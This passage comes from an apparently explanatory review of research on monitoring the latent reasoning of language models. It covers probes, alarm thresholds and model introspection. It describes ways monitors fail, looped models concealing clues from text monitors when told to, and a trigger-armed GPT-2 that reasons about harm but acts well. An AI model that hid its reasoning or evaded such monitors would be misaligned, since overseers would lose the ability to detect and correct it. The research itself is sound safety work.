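Words recovered from latent steps followed a similar pattern. In mathematics, a monitor reading the logit lens's words did about as well on latent models as a text monitor did on written reasoning. In question answering, the words were mostly useless. SIM-CoT's second network didn't help on either task. On a question about where to find fish for sale, it output "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" for several latent steps.

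### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The probe was the best monitor for most models and tasks. Ferreira and colleagues also tested it on SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and SIQA (questions about social situations), which neither the models nor the probes had been trained on. The table gives AUROC averaged over the saved versions of each model. The figures for GSM8K and ECQA are approximate because they come from subtracting the reported changes.

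| Training | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. The mathematics results support this well. On GSM8K the probe did equally well on all four models, and on SVAMP the gap between written reasoning and the weaker latent model was only 0.06. Access made a large difference on SIQA, where the probe scored 0.76 on the model with written reasoning and the text monitor scored 0.64.

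The conclusion is weaker for question answering when the questions are unfamiliar. From ECQA to SIQA, the probe's score fell by 0.05 or 0.06 on the models with written reasoning or none, but by 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT. On SIM-CoT, its score on SIQA was close to chance and below that of the exact-match rule, which scored 0.63. A developer who tested that probe only on familiar questions would have thought it worked reasonably well.

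### What the probe was reading

A good score on a latent model doesn't show that the probe read the latent reasoning. The probe also scored 0.90 on SVAMP and 0.88 on SIQA, the best SIQA result, on the model with no written or latent reasoning steps. The hidden state at the answer can draw on the question and the hint directly through attention, so it can hold evidence that the model relied on the hint even if that evidence never passed through a latent step.

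The probe may just have been measuring how hard the question was. By the end of the extra training, the models nearly always gave the right answer when they had a hint, so relying on the hint amounted to getting the question wrong without it. A monitor can therefore do well by judging which questions are too hard for the model. That would explain why a text monitor scored 0.87 on SVAMP for the model with no reasoning, even though the monitor was given only the question, the hint and the answer. Judging difficulty is a legitimate way to detect reliance on hints, but it wouldn't help detect misbehaviour unrelated to difficulty.

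Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes on the reasoning without the answer, and these could partly detect reliance from the latent steps. In mathematics, the probes did better than a monitor that read the words the logit lens produced for those steps, but for written reasoning the text monitor mostly did better than the probe. Scores were generally lower in question answering.

This is better evidence that the latent steps contain something relevant, but they come after the hint and can attend to it, so a latent state may carry a copy of the hint, or a sign that the question is hard, that plays no part in any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from Qwen3 8B with 99 percent accuracy at the start of its written reasoning and 95 percent at the end, but accuracy in the middle was only about chance level. To find out what the latent steps add, a researcher could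 train another probe on the model's state at the last word of the prompt, before the first latent step, and see whether the probe on the latent steps does better.

There is also a mathematical limit on what any probe can add. In Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, it takes this form:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

O is everything that went into the model, A is the hidden states and Y is the behaviour to detect. The equation means that the states give no further information about Y to someone who already knows O, because the weights and the input fully determine the states. In practice, no reader has the computing power to work everything out from the input, and a probe is useful because the model has already done that computation.

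### Looped models

Ferreira and colleagues tested continuous thoughts but not looped models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested looped models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, but only with monitors that read text. They put the correct answer or some other decisive clue into a question and measured how often a monitor could tell from the written reasoning that the model had used it.

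The Ouro models normally use four loops. When the smaller model was told to conceal the clue, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering. On five other tasks, varying the number of loops changed the scores little or produced no clear trend. The reasoning didn't get consistently shorter, and changes in accuracy didn't explain the drop.

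In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops repeatedly called the user's guess its target. With six loops it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. Extra loops can therefore make written reasoning less informative. But Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model designed to loop twice, was on average easier to monitor than all six ordinary models in the comparison when it wasn't told to conceal anything. The models also differed in their training, so this only shows that looping doesn't always make a model hard to monitor.

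A probe could read a looped model's state after every pass. Neither study tested whether such a probe could make up for the information missing from the text.

### Bad reasoning behind a good answer

Using a correct hint is a mild kind of misbehaviour. It would be more worrying if a model reasoned about how to do harm but then behaved well, perhaps because the moment wasn't right. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried to create this situation in a continuous-thought model.

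Ramjee assembled 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a good and a bad way to act, and set aside 10,000 for training. GPT-4o wrote five steps of good reasoning and five of bad reasoning for each scenario. In one scenario, Jack never repaid the $10,000 a friend lent him. The good reasoning ends with Jack giving the friend $12,000, and the bad reasoning ends with him claiming he repaid the loan by donating the money to charity.

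Ramjee trained the smallest GPT-2 with Coconut's method, using two special tokens at the start of the prompt as triggers. In the training examples, the arming trigger was paired with bad reasoning, and the release trigger was paired with bad actions only when the arming trigger was also present. The last column shows how often the trained model acted well on 1,000 new scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o.

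| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Good actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good | Good | 94.2% |
| Release only | Good | Good | 93.8% |
| Arming only | Bad | Good | 91.7% |
| Both | Bad | Bad | 12.4% |

With only the arming trigger, the model acted almost as well as with no trigger. Ramjee calls its latent state "armed" here because adding the release trigger makes the action bad. With this definition, researchers can label every example without interpreting the vectors.

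Ramjee then trained a separate linear probe on each of the model's six continuous thoughts to distinguish runs with both triggers, which usually ended badly, from runs with only the release trigger, which usually ended well. Ramjee tested whether the probes could also distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger. Both of these usually end well, so a probe that only predicted bad actions should fail.

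The probe was right 89.4 percent of the time at the first thought (AUROC 0.951). Its accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3 percent at the sixth (AUROC 0.651). A more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies 74.0 percent at the sixth thought, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Averaging all six thoughts before applying a probe gave 68.7 percent accuracy.

Ramjee interprets the decline as planning followed by suppression, in which the model first considers the bad action and then moves towards the good one. The vectors moved in the same way. At the first thought, armed states were more similar to states from runs with both triggers, and by the sixth they were more similar to states from runs with none. Ramjee recommends monitoring the earliest latent steps.

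That advice may not apply to other models. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) used probes on written reasoning to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses flagged with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

Ramjee's results also have a simpler explanation. The arming trigger was present in every positive example, in both training and testing, so the probes may have detected the trigger instead of any bad reasoning. Ramjee's design controls for the release trigger, which appears in both training classes, but not for the arming trigger. A trace of a token at the start of the prompt could well be strongest in the first thought and fade afterwards.

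The release trigger left almost no trace in the states when it appeared alone, so not every unusual token has this effect. But the arming trigger determined what kind of reasoning came next, so keeping track of it was useful. A fairer test would train the model with two different arming triggers, then train the probe on one and test it on the other.

The bad actions also may not have come from the continuous thoughts, because the model can attend directly to both triggers in the prompt when it writes its action. Ramjee didn't replace the thoughts to see whether the action changed, and in the deletion and swapping experiments described earlier, Coconut's thoughts were sometimes only placeholders. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can detect a condition that isn't visible in the output, but not whether that condition included any reasoning about harm.

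### From a good score to a useful alarm

A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. Gao tested a probe on an agent built from Qwen2.5 7B that received malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

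A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every guilty case when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose that out of 100 innocent cases, eight score higher than every guilty case and the other 92 score lower than every guilty case. The AUROC is 0.92. But a developer who can accept only five false alarms has to set the threshold among those top eight, so the monitor catches no guilty cases.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it looks, and it looks at each of six continuous thoughts, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

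1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

This assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely for thoughts in the same chain. The true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. A developer can avoid the problem by setting one threshold for the whole run. Gao calculates that the developer would need at least 59 independent innocent runs to be 95 percent confident that the threshold keeps false alarms below 5 percent.

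If misbehaviour were rare, Ramjee's probe would also raise many more false alarms than correct ones. At the first thought, it flagged 887 of 1,000 armed runs and 94 of 1,000 runs with no trigger. At these rates, if one run in 1,000 were armed, 100,000 runs would produce about 89 correct alarms and 9,400 false ones.

Someone would have to sort through them, and written reasoning helps with that. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe that takes little compute handles the clear cases and passes about 8 percent of cases to a language model that reads the text. The combination made fewer errors than either alone. A developer could use the same setup to monitor a latent model, but the second model would have only the prompt, the answer and whatever a verbalizer or lens could recover from the steps in between.

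### Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may simply have learned a response to the name, as an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without aiming to make Alice believe something false. A detector that works on this model might not work on one that deceives people to get something. The same doubt applies to Ramjee's triggers. Telling a model to play a deceptive character doesn't solve the problem, since the model may only be following instructions.

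Ferreira and colleagues avoid these questions by defining reliance as a difference between two runs, which anyone can check without knowing what the model intended. This works because they know what to remove from the prompt for the second run. If a model had its own reasons to mislead a user, there might be no single sentence to remove.

Both latent-reasoning experiments also had to train the misbehaviour into the model. Training on hundreds or thousands of similar examples may leave a clearer and more uniform trace than misbehaviour that arises by itself. Each experiment used only one small base model, Llama 3.2 1B or GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Larger models often seem to depend less on their latent steps, so the evidence of misbehaviour might be outside those steps.

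Even a probe with good labels can fail on unfamiliar inputs. The Gemini team found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Probes can also lose accuracy when a model is optimised against them.

More and better probes would still cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought to label. A probe for reliance on hints can't be expected to detect code sabotage. Someone reading a chain of thought to look for one problem can notice a different one, as long as the model writes about it. This matters most after something has gone wrong, when investigators don't yet know what to look for. Investigators of the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face relied heavily on written reasoning. With a latent model, they would have to start from the saved states and use tools such as verbalizers, which can identify unexpected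 topics but can also produce false statements.

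## Does the model know its own hidden states better than an observer does?

A language model has privileged access to its hidden states if it knows them better than an observer does. Researchers usually test for this by asking the model about itself, giving an observer the same outside evidence, and comparing their accuracy. If the observer does just as well, the model's answer may be an inference that anyone could make from that evidence.

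Whether a model knows its own hidden states better than an observer does depends on what the observer can see. In most experiments, the observer is another language model that sees only text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly defines privileged access as access to internal variables that people can't reliably work out from behaviour. It is much harder for a model to outperform an observer who can read the hidden states.

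### Predicting one's own answers

The usual form of this test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without writing any reasoning, a property of the answer it would give, such as the answer's second character. They then ran the model on the prompt to check the prediction. The observer was a second model trained on just as many examples of the first model's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on tasks that neither model had trained on.

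| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable of the two. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further, without any questions about itself, to change its behaviour. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

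"Looking Inward" suggests that models predict features of their own answers by simulating themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might form "Fuji" in its middle layers and then pick out the "u". If so, the model repeats the computation rather than inspecting it, and anyone with the weights can get a more accurate answer by running the prompt. Simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story.

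The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would change their own answers, which is the question closest to the monitoring experiments. Llama correctly predicted whether its answer would change 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so for Llama 76.5 percent of the time.

A model might also predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured which one a model was more likely to write (D) and which one it preferred when asked (M):

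D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)
M = log P("1") − log P("2")

If a model has privileged access, its M should follow its own D more closely than the D of a nearly identical model, but it didn't. The correlations never exceeded 0.25. They were higher for more similar models, but pairing a model with itself gave no further increase. This doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training.

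Another positive result fits the similarity explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what directions in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own directions, while the unrelated Qwen3 8B scored 70. The researchers interpret this gap as privileged access. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77 on the same directions, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64 to 74 once the researchers fitted a conversion from the small model's vectors to its own. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing a format, which an observer can get by using a closely related model.

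*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. But none of the other models came from the same family as the model being explained, so the experiment doesn't show whether a related model's explanations would have helped as much.

### Reporting a planted concept

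Predicting behaviour is different from reporting what a hidden state contains at a given moment. To check such a report, a researcher has to know what the state contains, and one way to know is to put something there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's state after a request like "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then added the resulting vector v to the model's states in a different conversation:

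h′ = h + α v

Here α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. A trial counted only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply. The vectors also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions. But the prompt had told the model what to look for, and when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that Opus 4.1 had recognized the injection.

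Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B detected an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent, again with no false alarms. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time and Llama at most 12.9 percent. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Qwen named the right concept much less often when the researchers stopped adding the vector before its reply began. The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that correct names come mostly from the vector pushing the model towards the word.

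Some of the detections may not be introspection. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injections too. They couldn't tell injections from prompt manipulations even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, as would happen if they were only detecting that something was unusual.

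A model may have information about an injection that it fails to report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to the injection and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Removing the direction in the hidden states that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training models to deny having thoughts may therefore suppress some reports they could otherwise make.

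### An observer who can read the states

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports with a linear probe's predictions. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its states at one of them, and asked the model which one. The probe predicted the sentence from the model's state in a middle layer.

| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's own answer |
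|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to read long before the model could report it, and some of it was there before training. The vector was four times as long as a typical state, which made the task easy. When the researchers added it six layers higher, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

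*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a wider gap. Eight models with up to 15 billion parameters had to say whether something had altered their computation, and their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance level. Ferrara also tested probes on two of the models, and they were right 95.8 percent of the time on one and 75 percent on the other. One of the eight models always gave the same answer, but it was less confident when its computation had been altered, and using its confidence alone to detect the change gave an AUROC of 0.647.

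These comparisons favour the probes because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it did so almost perfectly, even for directions it hadn't seen in training. So a model can learn to do this task as well as an outside observer, but neither study found a model that did it better.

### What should count as introspection?

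In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan use a lenient definition of introspection, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it. They accept as an example a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks words.

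*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. For example, someone might wake up with a fever and report it after reading a thermometer that an experimenter has just used on them, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. For introspection, the paper requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's tests, four models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

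A third requirement is that the model internally represent its state as a state. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports would be accurate and caused by the change, but the rule would have no such representation. Lindsey also lists this requirement, and says that his experiments don't directly show that models meet it.

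| Requirement | Predicting one's own answers | Detecting an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and caused by the state | Probably met after training | Met in some trials |
| Better than an observer with only the text | Met against unrelated models, doubtful against similar ones | Met, since the text doesn't reveal the injection |
| Better than an observer with the hidden states | Not met, since the observer can run the model | Not met, since probes do better |
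| Based on a representation of the state as such | Not shown | Not shown |

The model doesn't have a computational advantage over an observer either. Rubin's probe multiplies 5,120 numbers by nine sets of weights, which takes 46,080 multiplications. The model needs roughly 20 billion to get from the same layer to its own answer. Training the probe takes extra work, but it required only 288 labelled trials.

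The right requirement depends on the purpose. A customer who sees only text could benefit from an accurate report even if a probe would do better, provided there is some way to tell that the state caused the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed such a check in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for invented characters with hidden preferences, without training it to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model chose well but described its choices poorly (its descriptions had a correlation of 0.25 with its actual choices). The correlation later reached 0.83. Models that described their choices accurately used more of the same components for choosing and describing. But this check requires looking inside the model. Privacy depends on the comparison with an observer, because a state that an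 observer can identify equally well isn't private to the model, even if it causes the model's report.

### What this means for latent steps

In these experiments, nobody asked a model about its continuous thoughts or the passes of a loop. An experimenter could change the total in CODI's latent vector from 39 to 41, as in the patching test on the medals problem, and then ask the model what total it had reached. An answer of 41 would mean that its report depended on the latent step, whereas it might have reached 39 by recalculating the total from the question. Comparing the model's answers with those of an observer who tries to read the same vector with the logit lens would show whether the model had any advantage.

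A small CODI model would probably be bad at reporting its own hidden states, since it has learned to solve problems but not to describe how it solves them. In the experiments above, self-reports without special training worked best in much larger models. One advantage of Coconut and CODI is that a continuous thought re-enters the model at the bottom, where every layer can use it. Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate self-reports appeared when the model stored the relevant information in earlier layers. Huginn is worse placed than an observer when it runs with a fixed-size cache, because its later passes overwrite what the first one stored. An observer who saved every state still has that record when the model is asked about its first pass.

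A model might also have special control over its hidden states, changing them at will without changing its text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score based on a probe of its hidden states, and it had to raise the score without knowing what the probe measured. The effects were small and inconsistent. In one set of tests, the probe's reading rose about as much with random scores as with real ones. Lindsey's models could strengthen a concept in their hidden states while copying an unrelated sentence, but only after he had told them which concept to think about.

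On this evidence, a latent step that the model can't report isn't private to the model, because there is no sign that the model knows it either. Similarly, a person's blood pressure is inside the body and affects how it works, but the person usually learns it from the same instrument as the doctor. Where a probe reads a state better than the model reports it, the observer has better access. For properties without a probe, such as what a latent step contributes to a plan, nobody has yet compared the model's account with an observer's.
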